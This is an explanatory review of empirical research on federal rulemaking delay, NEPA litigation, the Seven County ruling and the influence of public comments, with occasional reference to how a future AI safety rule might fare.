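In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee studied the Department of the Interior because its main rule-writing agencies had existed throughout the period from 1950 to 1990. They compared the department's proposed rules from before and after the end of 1975, about 2,800 in all. According to the thesis, courts, Congress and the White House had burdened rulemaking with extra requirements by the later period. If the thesis is right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975,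 abandoned more proposals, taken longer over the rest and relied more on documents that need no public comment.

Only the prediction about delay clearly came true. The department's average yearly output of rules rose by more than half, it finished close to 90% of its proposals in both periods, and regulations issued without comment did not obviously increase. But rules took much longer to go from published proposal to final version. The department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days in the earlier period and only about 40% in the later one. The time it took to finish 90% of them doubled from one year to two.

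Yackee and Yackee doubt that this is a serious problem, because the vast majority of rules took less than two years and only 17 took five or more. They also think the public benefited from the extra time. In 1959 the National Park Service could issue a rule after stating only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without describing the comments. Its average final rule grew from 849 words to about 4,000 between the two periods, partly because it had begun to answer comments.

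The rise in output is weaker evidence than it looks, because a department with more work can issue more rules even while each one becomes harder to finish. Congress gave the department a lot of new work, above all in the Endangered Species Act of 1973. By the late 1980s, rules under that act made up most of the Fish and Wildlife Service's rulemaking.

In an earlier article, the same two researchers studied 14,495 rules that agencies across the government began between 1988 and 2006, and estimated that most would take well under two years. Rules that the White House budget office reviewed tended to move faster than others, as the law professor Cary Coglianese explained in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. The researchers suspected this was because agencies paid more attention to those rules. But among the few rules that had already stalled for other reasons, White House review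 was associated with extra delay.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that Yackee and Yackee tested the wrong claim. He accepts that agencies can issue routine rules quickly. In his view, ossification affects the hundred or so high-stakes rules a year that face determined opponents, and a study of thousands of mostly routine rules can't reveal much about those. He admits that supporters of the ossification thesis, himself included, have often described it too broadly.

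Pierce also objects to measuring the time a rule takes from its proposal. Agencies do much of the work before then, partly because courts expect the final rule to stay close to what the agency proposed. He relies on *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution. On average, the agency spent about four years on a rule before proposing it and 1.5 years afterwards. Pierce applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that rules that seemed to take two years really took six to eight.

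That is a stretch, because pollution standards for factories need far more technical research than many of Interior's rules, and two years was slow for Interior anyway. But Pierce is right that the missing years matter, and they would matter for AI too, because a regulator would have to study the models and decide how to test them before proposing a rule.

As an example of how fast an agency can be, Pierce describes a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions but had to follow almost no other procedures, and courts could not review what it did. Within five years it had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80%. The modern road safety agency, by contrast, needed almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. These are two cases from different centuries, and Pierce concedes that nobody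 had yet systematically measured the full time and staff that major rules require.

Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise?*, examined the EPA, which has many contentious rules. The agency generally finalised the rules it issued between 2001 and 2005 within 1.5 to 2 years, although critics had claimed that the process often took three to five. The strictest requirements from Congress and the White House did not add much time. Johnson warns, however, that a faster average could be a symptom of ossification, because an agency that gives up on its most contentious rules will finish the rest sooner.

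The 13-month figure comes from an article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It covers 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014, generally those with an economic effect of at least $100 million. The period measured runs from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in preparation, to the publication of the final version, so it excludes any later lawsuit. The median was 401 days. Excluding 22 rules that agencies issued without first listing or proposing them, the median was 440 days. About 11% of the rules took more than five years.

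This evidence comes closer to the rules Pierce cares about, and it suggests that even major rules usually move at a reasonable pace. But agencies varied widely. The agency that runs Medicare took just over a year for its median rule, and the EPA's air office typically took 2.5 years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose rules nearly always meet strong industry resistance, issued only four in the whole period, which took ten years on average.

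A contested AI safety rule would probably resemble the air office's rules more than Medicare's, because it would involve complicated technical evidence and wealthy opponents. If procedure caused all of a 30-month delay, a rule that mattered for five years would have to become twice as good to justify the wait, compared with 28% better for a 13-month delay (ignoring lawsuits in both cases). Political priority could shorten the delay. After Congress passed major laws on banking and health insurance in 2010, agencies completed 61 major rules under them in about two years, though analysis tends to suffer when rules move that fast, according to the Cato Institute article.

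### What the clocks miss

Suppose officials begin studying a hazard in January 2020, list a planned rule in January 2022, propose it in January 2024 and publish the final version in July 2025. The rule took 1.5 years measured from the proposal, as Yackee and Yackee did for Interior, 3.5 years measured from the listing, as in *Regulation*, and 5.5 years measured from the first work on the rule. The longest figure is the most useful for someone waiting for protection, but it overstates the delay caused by procedure, because any competent regulator would need some of that time to understand the hazard.

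Data on how long rulemaking takes can't include rules that agencies never proposed. The Interior Department finished almost nine in ten of its proposals, which could mean that the process was manageable or that officials proposed only what they expected to finish. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they can't test the second possibility. Similarly, a developer who expects a five-year infrastructure review may redesign the project, build on private land or give up, and the original plan won't appear in the government's data on completed reviews.

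The delay that public participation causes is even harder to isolate. For EISs that agencies completed between 2010 and mid-2018, the draft took an average of 2.6 years, the final version another 1.5, and the decision about five months more. People comment on the draft during the middle stage, which takes only a third of the total time, and the agency may also be revising its own analysis then. But participation can also slow the first stage, because the agency takes comments at the outset, and officials who expect hostile comments later may write a longer, more cautious draft.

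Comparing fast projects with slow ones doesn't solve this, because the projects differ in too many other ways. For example, projects on a federal dashboard meant to speed up permits took longer than others, perhaps because officials had chosen especially large and difficult ones for it.

Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, concludes that several kinds of evidence together strongly support the view that permitting substantially hinders infrastructure construction, but that existing studies don't allow a reliable estimate of how much. Even if Congress repealed all the permitting laws, officials might still do many of the same studies by choice or because other laws required them. Bagley thinks most of the cost comes from what agencies and developers do to avoid losing in court, so he expects time limits to achieve little unless Congress also changes the incentives that the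 risk of a lawsuit creates.

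## What court records show about lawsuits and delay

If fear of losing in court causes most of the burden of permitting, as Bagley thinks, it matters how often opponents sue. Two well-known studies conflict less than they seem to on this question, because they divide the lawsuits by different totals. One found one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA decisions. The other found lawsuits against 28% of large energy and transport projects, including nearly two-thirds of solar farms.

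### One in 450, or more than one in four

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) used surveys in which agencies told the Council on Environmental Quality about their NEPA lawsuits from 2001 to 2013. They reported 1,499 new suits, or about 115 a year, and the yearly number fell by 30% over the period. Nobody keeps a central count of NEPA decisions, so Ruple and Race estimated roughly 51,000 a year from the number of environmental impact statements, which the EPA records, assuming that these made up about 1% of all reviews. They concluded that critics may overstate the burden of NEPA lawsuits, and they advised against strict deadlines and page limits. The study came from the University of Utah's law school, with money from a conservation funder that had no say in its content.

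In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) searched legal databases for lawsuits over 355 large projects that had a final environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had sued over 100 of the projects, and 89 of those 100 faced at least one NEPA claim. Lawsuits were filed over 64% of solar farms (of which there were only 22), 31% of power lines and 20% of highway improvements. Bennon and Wilson think the debate about permitting has concentrated on paperwork and neglected the courts.

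Most of the 51,000 decisions are categorical exclusions for minor actions that aren't worth suing over. If agencies made 45,000 decisions in a year and opponents sued over 100 of them, the overall rate would be one in 450. If 150 of those decisions were large projects and 42 of them ended up in court, the rate for large projects would be 28%. The remaining 58 suits would be spread across 44,850 decisions, a rate of about 0.13%. Both headline figures would then be correct, and a large project would be about 200 times as likely to face a suit as any other decision.

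In Ruple and Race's own data, courts ruled on the adequacy of about 16% of final environmental impact statements (EISs), and more cases may have settled before a ruling. Adelman and Glicksman, in *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, report that opponents challenge 20% of EISs.

| What the study counted | Share that opponents took to court | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
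| All NEPA decisions, 2001–2013 | 0.22% | Ruple and Race |
| Final EISs, 2001–2013 | 16% (rulings only) | Ruple and Race |
| All EISs | 20% | Adelman and Glicksman |
| Large energy and transport projects with an EIS, 2010–2018 | 28% | Bennon and Wilson |
| Solar farms with an EIS, 2010–2018 | 64% of 22 | Bennon and Wilson |
| Solar farms with an EIS, 2009–2023 | 38% of 32 | Resources |
| Wind farms with an EIS, 2009–2023 | 50% of 16 | Resources |

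The solar figures need careful interpretation. Most solar farms need no NEPA review, and those that had one account for a small part of the solar power built in those years. The two solar rates also differ a lot, perhaps partly because many of the suits came from one unusual episode. Every suit Resources found against a Bureau of Land Management review concerned a project that the Obama administration had put on a fast track.

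Still, it is odd that an environmental law leads to so many suits against solar farms. Bennon and Wilson argue that people sue over local harm, such as damage to a habitat. The judge then asks only whether the agency studied that harm properly, and doesn't weigh it against the benefit to the climate.

A binding safety rule for frontier models would have wealthy opponents and little in common with a routine exclusion, so the litigation rate for large projects is probably the better guide to how likely the rule is to end up in court.

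### Do slower reviews attract fewer lawsuits?

Ruple and Race also compared how long eight agencies took to complete their environmental impact statements (EISs) with how often opponents sued them. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years and faced about 30% of the lawsuits expected from its share of EISs. The Forest Service took 2.9 years and faced 40% more lawsuits than expected. Ruple and Race warn that an agency could save time on a review but lose it in court.

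Eight agencies are too few to establish this pattern. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in five. Some agencies also clearly don't fit it. The Defense Department, without its Army Corps of Engineers, was nearly as quick as the Forest Service and faced few suits, while the Fish and Wildlife Service took 4.2 years and faced almost twice its share of suits. The kind of work an agency does may affect how often it is sued more than its speed does, since logging in national forests, for example, has well-organised opponents.

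Bennon and Wilson found a similar pattern across industries. Solar farms averaged 2.4 years in review and new highways 9.6 years, but opponents sued over only 26% of the highways. Bennon and Wilson argue that private investors are in a hurry and would rather finish the review and risk a lawsuit, while public agencies can take the time to keep revising a study until it is hard to challenge in court, a practice called litigation-proofing.

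Even if the extra review time does prevent lawsuits, it may add more delay than it avoids. If two more years of review cut the chance of a suit from 64% to 26%, and a suit would hold the project up for 23 months (Adelman and Glicksman's estimate of how long a typical NEPA case lasts), the agency would add 24 months of review to avoid an average of about nine months of delay. The extra time is easier to justify if losing in court would mean redoing the whole review, or if the extra work makes the project better.

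### Elapsed time and added delay

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants Congress to limit NEPA litigation, produced the most quoted figures on how long lawsuits take. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 federal appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal.

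The institute's figures measure elapsed time, but people often cite the 4.2 years as the delay that a lawsuit causes. The institute encourages this by saying that litigation "delayed" energy projects by an average of 3.9 years. For example, opponents of a wind farm whose EIS comes out in January 2015 might sue in June, lose, appeal, and lose again in March 2019, about 4.2 years after publication. If no judge stops the work and the company builds the wind farm from 2016 to 2018, as planned, the lawsuit adds no delay. If the banks refuse to lend until the case is over, it adds about three years, but the elapsed time is 4.2 years in both cases.

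The institute's favourite example shows how hard it is to separate the two. In 2012 the Forest Service finished its review of the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn parts of a Californian forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not looked hard enough at the effects on the northern spotted owl, and halted the project. The agency supplied more analysis, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court sided with the agency in June 2019. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, a huge fire burned the whole site.

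About seven years passed between the review and the end of the appeal, but the court's order lasted only 13 months. The lawsuit may well have discouraged the Forest Service from starting before the order, but it is a less convincing explanation for the delay in the year after the appeal. The institute accepts that nobody can determine how much the delay contributed to the fire.

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, a 2025 follow-up, is more useful because it includes trial courts and measures time from the start of the suit. In more than 1,400 cases, the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. Even these figures may be too high. Law professor Eric Biber points out in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that the legal database the study used misses many suits that end without a published decision,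 and those may well be the quick ones.

A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop a project, and judges seldom order an early halt. In Ruple and Race's data, plaintiffs won a temporary order in 128 cases, compared with 1,499 suits filed. A developer may wait anyway, because losing later could leave it with a half-built project and no permit.

The best available test of whether lawsuits add delay compares projects that opponents challenged in court with projects they didn't. Resources made this comparison for wind and solar farms and found that both groups took about the same time on average after the review ended. This suggests that lawsuits often coincide with other causes of delay.

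However, the comparison leaves out the three projects that lawsuits hurt most, all of which failed partly because of them. Six others waited a long time for final court decisions, and *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, the report behind the article, reports that the losing side appealed in most cases. Without the lawsuits, the sued projects might also have been faster than the rest, because many were already on the government's fast track. With only 20 sued projects in the sample, the comparison could easily miss a real delay of several months.

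Plaintiffs filed 23 of the 27 cases within 120 days of the government's decision, so giving opponents less time to sue, as some reformers want, would have made little difference to these projects.

### Judges and presidents

The law professors Adelman and Glicksman studied NEPA cases from 2001 to 2015, under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They think claims that NEPA is a heavy burden have little basis in fact. They found that plaintiffs in trial courts were 2.8 times as likely to win under Bush as under Obama. These plaintiffs were also 2.5 times as likely to win in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, as elsewhere, and almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president.

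Judges' party mattered most when a Republican was president. Under Bush, plaintiffs won 38% of appeals before panels with a Democratic majority and 17% before panels with a Republican one. Under Obama the gap almost vanished. Adelman and Glicksman's explanation is that a Democratic appointee under Bush might favour the environmental law and distrust the administration, both of which would help the plaintiff. Under Obama the same judge might favour both the law and the administration, so sympathy for one would offset sympathy for the other.

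The same agency could therefore write the same review and have quite different odds of winning, depending on the year and the court. That uncertainty gives officials a reason to over-prepare even if they usually win. It also makes an overall win rate hard to interpret.

### What a high win rate can show

Agencies win about 80% of NEPA appeals, not much more than the roughly 70% they win in court challenges of all kinds. Their win rate therefore doesn't show that most NEPA suits are frivolous, though the Breakthrough Institute's recommendations lean toward that view. Environmental groups also do better than other plaintiffs. In Adelman and Glicksman's data, they won 35% of trial court cases, compared with 16% for everyone else. Adelman and Glicksman, like Ruple and Race, see this higher success rate as a sign that environmental groups choose cases on their merits. It is reasonable evidence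 that these groups don't file hopeless suits just to cause delay. But Adelman and Glicksman concede that a group with a good legal case may also want to delay the project.

Agencies might instead win because the threat of a suit has made them careful. If so, the agencies that have been sued most should win more often than the rest, but Adelman and Glicksman didn't find this pattern, though they had expected to. They suspected, however, that the Bush administration's reviews were less careful, which would help explain why environmental groups' success rate in trial courts fell from 45% under Bush to 24% under Obama.

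Agencies can also have a high win rate because they settle the cases they would probably lose. Suppose that out of 100 suits, agencies settle 30 that they recognise as strong, and plaintiffs win 14 of the remaining 70. Agencies then win 80% of the cases that reach a judge, although plaintiffs got something in 44 of the 100 suits. Settlements are common. In samples of trial court cases, 40% ended in a settlement or dismissal under Bush and 29% under Obama.

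The results also depend on how researchers count wins. A study of appeals would record the Smokey Project as a Forest Service victory, even though the agency had first lost and had to redo its analysis.

So the win rate can't show whether plaintiffs have litigation leverage, because a developer can lose money waiting for even a weak suit to fail. If a developer would lose $2 million for each month of delay and expects a suit to take 19 months, it would save money by settling for less than $38 million, even if it was certain to win. A settlement could therefore mean that the suit was strong, or that waiting would have cost the developer more than settling.

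There is some direct evidence of such bargains. Bennon and Wilson describe how the planners of Boston's "Big Dig", a huge road tunnel project, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce its effects, partly to keep opponents out of court. The agreements accounted for about half of the total cost, though some of that money must have bought real improvements for the neighbours.

Officials also respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Forest Service staff surveyed about how they decide whether a project needs an environmental impact statement (EIS) often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects. The threat gives people who might sue some leverage, though it affects the paperwork more than what happens to the forest.

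Bennon and Wilson also found that developers were more likely to cancel projects that had faced a lawsuit, even after allowing for the type of project. This fits the leverage claim but doesn't prove it, because an unpopular or badly planned project is more likely to attract a lawsuit and also more likely to be cancelled even without one.

AI companies would probably be the ones suing over an AI safety rule, and they would gain from delay only if a judge suspended the rule during the lawsuit. If the suspension lasted 19 months, a company that released a new top model every ten weeks would release about eight before it had to comply.

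### Cape Wind

The most famous example of leverage is Cape Wind, a planned offshore wind farm near Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024), which argues for reforming NEPA, reports that the government took eight years, from 2001 to 2009, to review and permit the project. Opponents backed by wealthy beachfront owners then fought it in court for another six years, with a strategy of "delay, delay, delay". The developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits by the institute's count, but the investors gave up, the utilities that had agreed to buy the electricity pulled out, and the project ended in 2015. The developer lost $100 million of his own money.

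If the count is right, Cape Wind's opponents lost almost every case and still stopped the project. A study that recorded only who won would list those cases as successes for the developer. Cape Wind shows that lawsuits can kill a project even without a settlement, if the plaintiffs can keep litigating until the developer's funding runs out.

Cape Wind is weaker evidence about how much of the damage came from lawsuits. Eight of the project's lost years came before the main court fight, when political opponents, including Senator Ted Kennedy, were calling for more review. The project might have survived the same suits if it had reached its investors sooner. It is also an extreme case, and reformers chose it for that reason.

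The institute accepts that few projects end this way, but argues that a developer can't know in advance whether its own will. If one project in fifty loses $100 million like this, the expected loss is $2 million per project, including those that nobody sues. Some developers will decide not to apply at all, leaving what the institute calls an "invisible graveyard" of projects.

Biber, who is much more sympathetic to NEPA, agrees that court records can't show the law's effect on projects that never reach court. In Legal Planet he argues that the threat of a suit may have made many of those projects better or worse. He suggests that researchers follow every proposal of a given type, such as all new power lines, from application to completion. That would at least show what share of the proposals opponents challenge in court.

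### Seven County and its first year

In the *Seven County* case, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies. The case concerned a new railway for carrying oil out of a remote part of Utah, and whether the board that approved it should have studied the effects of drilling and refining the oil. The Court ruled 8–0 in May 2025 that the board did not have to, because an agency can leave separate projects out of its review, even foreseeable ones.

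Under the ruling, judges must also accept any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness", according to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026). A court that finds a flaw in a review doesn't have to cancel the approval. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, welcomes the change.

Since the *Seven County* ruling, agencies have won more than 80% of the 44 decisions that WilmerHale examined. In a narrower count of appeals after the ruling, Danko (2026) found that agencies won 12 of 13 outright in 2025 and every one so far in 2026. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have also applied the ruling to environmental assessments.

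It is harder to say how much of this success is new, because agencies were already winning about 80% of appeals before the ruling. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 32 NEPA appeals in 2025, and agencies won 72% of them outright. If Danko's 13 cases are among them, agencies won only 11 of the other 19. That would mean agencies did much better after the ruling, but a few unusual cases could account for the difference. In the long run, the win rate may not be very informative, because plaintiffs who expect courts to defer to agencies will stop bringing their weaker cases.

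Agencies can still lose in court. WilmerHale describes a case in which a court cancelled a Forest Service review because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on meaningfully. In another, the Forest Service had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that only one outcome was possible. An agency that used the new freedom to skip real consultation would be taking a risk.

Opponents can also sue under a different law. WilmerHale expects more claims under statutes such as the Endangered Species Act, though some courts have begun to show the same deference in those cases.

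A lawsuit's leverage depends less on its odds of winning than on how long it takes. A suit that is sure to fail can still hold up a loan for 19 months. *Seven County* would reduce that pressure if weaker suits disappeared, if judges dismissed them sooner, or if lenders trusted that a flawed review would rarely cause a project to lose its permit. WilmerHale reports that courts have often left approvals in place while agencies fix small errors. But most of the decisions so far concern reviews that agencies wrote under the old rules, and Goldberg (2026), in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, reported that businesses had been too cautious to test the ruling's effect on development. Congress may write the Court's deference into the statute before that effect is known. The House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would do so, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg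 Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*.

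## Whether public comments change decisions

Lawyers have long suspected that agencies collect comments mainly to protect themselves in court. The legal scholar E. Donald Elliott called notice and comment "primarily a method for compiling a record for judicial review". He believes officials who really want to know what people think ask in some other way. *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk* quotes his remark and discusses a request for comments that drew more than 130,000 replies.

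Researchers have tested whether public comments change decisions by comparing agencies' drafts with their final decisions. Agencies change a great deal between the two, but it is much harder to tell how many of those changes they would have made without the comments.

### Environmental reviews before and after comment

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest numbers in favour of public comment. The study covers 108 environmental impact statements spanning 22 years, and records what agencies changed and the reasons they gave. Agencies changed the alternatives (the versions of the project under study) in 78 of the statements, and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for mitigation (reducing the damage) in 45, and credited comments in all of them. They switched to an entirely new preferred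 alternative less often, though the abstract gives conflicting figures for this (11% of cases and 21 out of 104).

In *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) found little evidence that public comments changed the emphasis of environmental impact statements (EISs) for 27 water and energy projects in California. They trained a neural network to sort the sentences of each EIS into seven topics, such as water, air, habitat and climate change. They reasoned that if the public complained mostly about habitat and the agency listened, the final EIS should devote more of its text to habitat than the draft did. The comments often had quite a different emphasis from the drafts, but the final versions had almost the same emphasis as the drafts, and none of the seven topics shifted by a statistically significant amount.

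These results can both be right, because an agency can change a project substantially without changing the balance of topics in a long document. A typical EIS in the California sample had about 5,400 sentences, and the software could assign a topic to roughly 2,000 of them. Suppose 600 of these are about wildlife. After reading the comments, the agency moves a power line away from an eagle's nest and adds 30 sentences about the new route and how work crews will protect the birds. The share of text about wildlife rises from 30% to 31%. Stava and colleagues would record changes to the alternative and the mitigation plan, while Ulibarri and colleagues would find almost no change in the balance of topics.

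An agency could even reverse its conclusion about a species without changing the number of words. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge this, but they read some of the documents themselves and found no substantial reversals. They also removed the appendices, where agencies usually answer their critics, before comparing the drafts with the final versions.

Findings also depend on whether a study counts comments or projects. Ulibarri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of comments on EISs, and up to 80% at some agencies, received only minimal acknowledgement. If an agency barely acknowledges 80 out of 100 comments but redesigns the project because of one of the others, it will look responsive only in a study that counts projects.

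Neither method measures the effect of the early round of comments, before the draft. Some of the California EISs mentioned ten or more early alternatives, but only two or three remained in the draft. Comparing drafts with final versions misses any influence people had on that early choice. Because the choice is made so early, people who first hear of a project when the draft appears may have little left to influence except the details.

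### How much of a proposed rule survives

Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* used software to compare 954 federal rules proposed from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions, matching individual obligations, meaning sentences that tell someone what they must, must not or may do. About 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Roughly 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and the final rules contained about 6,700 with no counterpart in the proposals. The survival rate was 57% at the Treasury and 19% at the Interior Department. Leahey concludes that agencies filter their proposed commands more than they edit them.

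Estimates of how much of a proposed rule survives into the final rule depend heavily on how researchers match the two texts. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments along with the rules they concerned, used language models to match provisions by meaning, and found that 57% of proposed provisions survived. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings and counted fairly loose similarities in the text as matches. By their method, the EPA dropped only 210 of 12,243 proposed obligations (1.7%).

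| Study | Rulemakings compared | What counts as survival | Share of obligations surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leahey | 954 | A sentence in the final rule has a recognisably similar structure | 32% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 | A language model judges that a provision in the final rule matches | 57% |
| Fan and Yao | 29, all at the EPA | Text in the final rule is at least loosely similar | 98% |

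The number of obligations that appear to change depends on how strictly a method matches them. If "the operator must inspect the boiler every month" becomes "boiler inspections are required monthly", a strict method might count one obligation removed and another added, although the operator's duty is the same. A loose method would count the obligation as surviving, but it might do the same if the inspections became yearly. When Fan and Yao also required an obligation to stay in the same numbered section of the rule, the share they classed as modified rose from 27% to 62%, largely because the EPA renumbers its sections.

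Leahey's figure does not prove that agencies abandon two-thirds of what they propose, but a proposal is often a poor guide to the final wording. An AI company that redesigned its safety tests to fit a proposed rule might have to redo some of that work when the final rule appeared.

Survival rates can't show why an agency rewrote a rule. The agency may have responded to public comments, but it may also have found its own mistakes, received orders from the White House, or waited so long that the facts changed.

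### Did the comments cause the changes?

Agencies answer many comments without changing the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao, it found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change in the rule's binding text. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the law requires agencies to consider and answer significant comments, not to agree with them. But an agency can cite a group often without changing its rule in response, so counting mentions is a bad way to measure the group's influence.

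Fan and Yao matched about 70,000 comments to individual obligations in the EPA rules. They found that the agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

The difference could arise even if the comments had no effect. For example, a contentious rule and a routine one might each have 100 obligations, and the EPA might revise 80% of the obligations in the contentious rule and 40% in the routine one, regardless of which ones people discussed. If commenters focused on 50 obligations in the contentious rule and only 10 in the routine one, a researcher who pooled the two rules would find that the EPA revised 73% of the heavily discussed obligations and 54% of the rest. This gap would exist because most of the heavily discussed obligations were in the rule the EPA revised more.

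Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the comments may have had no effect or a large one. Only 168 obligations were heavily discussed, too few to tell which.

Most of the EPA's revisions had no visible connection to comments. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, so even if the agency had revised all 684, nearly nine in ten revisions would have concerned obligations that nobody had mentioned. Fan and Yao think this counts against the idea that comments are the main reason rules change. But the true share of revisions unconnected to comments is probably lower. More than half of submissions to the EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations send their detailed arguments, and the researchers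 recovered the text of only a sample of these. A comment about one pollution limit can also force the agency to rewrite several related obligations.

Fan and Yao also found that the EPA revised obligations that had drawn opposition (62.3%) and those that had drawn support (68.3%) at similar rates. They read this as evidence against a simple model in which agencies add up preferences. But these rates don't distinguish between weakening an obligation and strengthening it. If the EPA weakened a limit because companies opposed it and strengthened a reporting duty because environmental groups wanted a stronger one, both changes would count as revisions, and both groups would have got what they wanted.

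Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to check whether phrases or claims from comments had gone into the final text. The model found such borrowing for 10.8% of comments about provisions the agency modified and 26% of comments linked to provisions new in the final rule. In another 11.8% and 32% of cases, respectively, the agency took up the substance in its own words. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of the cases labelled as direct borrowing.

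These percentages are higher than the overall success rate of comments because they cover only comments linked to provisions that the agency changed or added. Some shared phrases may also come from a statute or technical standard that both the commenter and the agency had read. Even so, some of the new obligations that Leahey's method would count as having no known source probably came from the public.

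The same data gives some reason to believe agencies when they say they agree with a comment. The commenter's wording went into the rule 74% of the time when the agency said it agreed, compared with 2.6% when it disagreed. The agency might have been planning those changes already, though.

### Why agencies credit the public

This possibility is the main weakness in the findings of Stava and colleagues, who relied on agencies' own explanations. An agency has good reasons to credit the public for a change. It may have to convince a judge that it considered the comments, and comments that asked for the change help to show that the change was a logical outgrowth of the proposal. The agency also looks better if it says it listened to the public than if it admits that it made a mistake or gave in to political pressure.

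Suppose the Forest Service publishes a draft environmental impact statement (EIS) for a planned road, and in March its staff visit the site and decide to move the road off an unstable slope. In April a hiking club asks the agency to move the road, and the final EIS describes the new route as a response to public comments. A researcher comparing the two documents would count this as influence, and only the staff's emails from March would show that they had already decided to move the road.

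Shapiro suggests in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can look responsive when they scale back the proposal. A regulator that wants companies to report serious accidents within three days could propose one day, receive hundreds of complaints and then settle on three. The change would match the comments even though they hadn't affected the result.

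In Stava and colleagues' data, agencies gave reasons other than comments, or no reason, for changes to the alternatives in nine of the 78 cases, which suggests that crediting comments wasn't purely automatic. It is harder to believe that comments prompted all 45 changes to mitigation, as the agencies reported. Agencies also hear from other parts of government and from their own scientists, so it would be surprising if none of those changes had started there.

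A count of credited changes can also understate the public's influence, because it leaves out anything officials changed in advance to head off objections.

### Which requests succeed

Shapiro compared different kinds of request in comments on 12 major rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and agencies made changes on 42% of them.

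| Type of comment | How often the agency agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Request to clarify the wording | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal argument | 14% |

Clarifications are easy for an agency to grant because it gives up little. A 38% success rate for substantive requests is more impressive, especially in major rules, where the stakes are high. But the figure weights all issues equally. If an agency grants an industry's four small requests and rejects its one request to scrap the rule, the industry has an 80% success rate despite losing on the issue it cared about most. Shapiro similarly suggests that agencies may look for concessions that leave the core of the rule intact.

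Whether one commenter or several raised an issue made no difference. Across these 12 rules, agencies rejected 65% of requests for stricter rules and 59% of requests for looser ones, so they only slightly favored commenters who wanted less regulation.

Legal arguments had the lowest success rate but drew the longest replies, which fits Elliott's view that agencies write with a judge in mind. Spangher and colleagues found that law firms mainly raise legal concerns (67% of the time) and industry mainly raises economic ones (63%), while individuals comment on many subjects. They see this as support for Wagner's theory of information capture, a common account of corporate influence, because agencies have to address legal and economic arguments. But their figures don't measure whether agencies accepted those arguments, and in the rules Shapiro studied, agencies usually rejected them. A rejected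 legal comment may still be worth writing if it helps a later lawsuit.

Open threats seem uncommon in public comments. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules. According to Fan and Yao, they found that most comments only supplied information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. However, banks have little need to make such threats openly, because agencies already know that banks can sue.

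### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups often ask thousands of people to send the same letter instead. Balla and colleagues studied about 1,000 such campaigns on EPA rules from 2012 to 2016. The typical letter was short, averaging 223 words, according to *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, a GW Regulatory Studies Center summary by one of the researchers. Half of the campaigns produced 408 letters or fewer, although a few very large ones raised the average to more than 10,000. Environmental groups sponsored most of the campaigns, but industry ran about 200.

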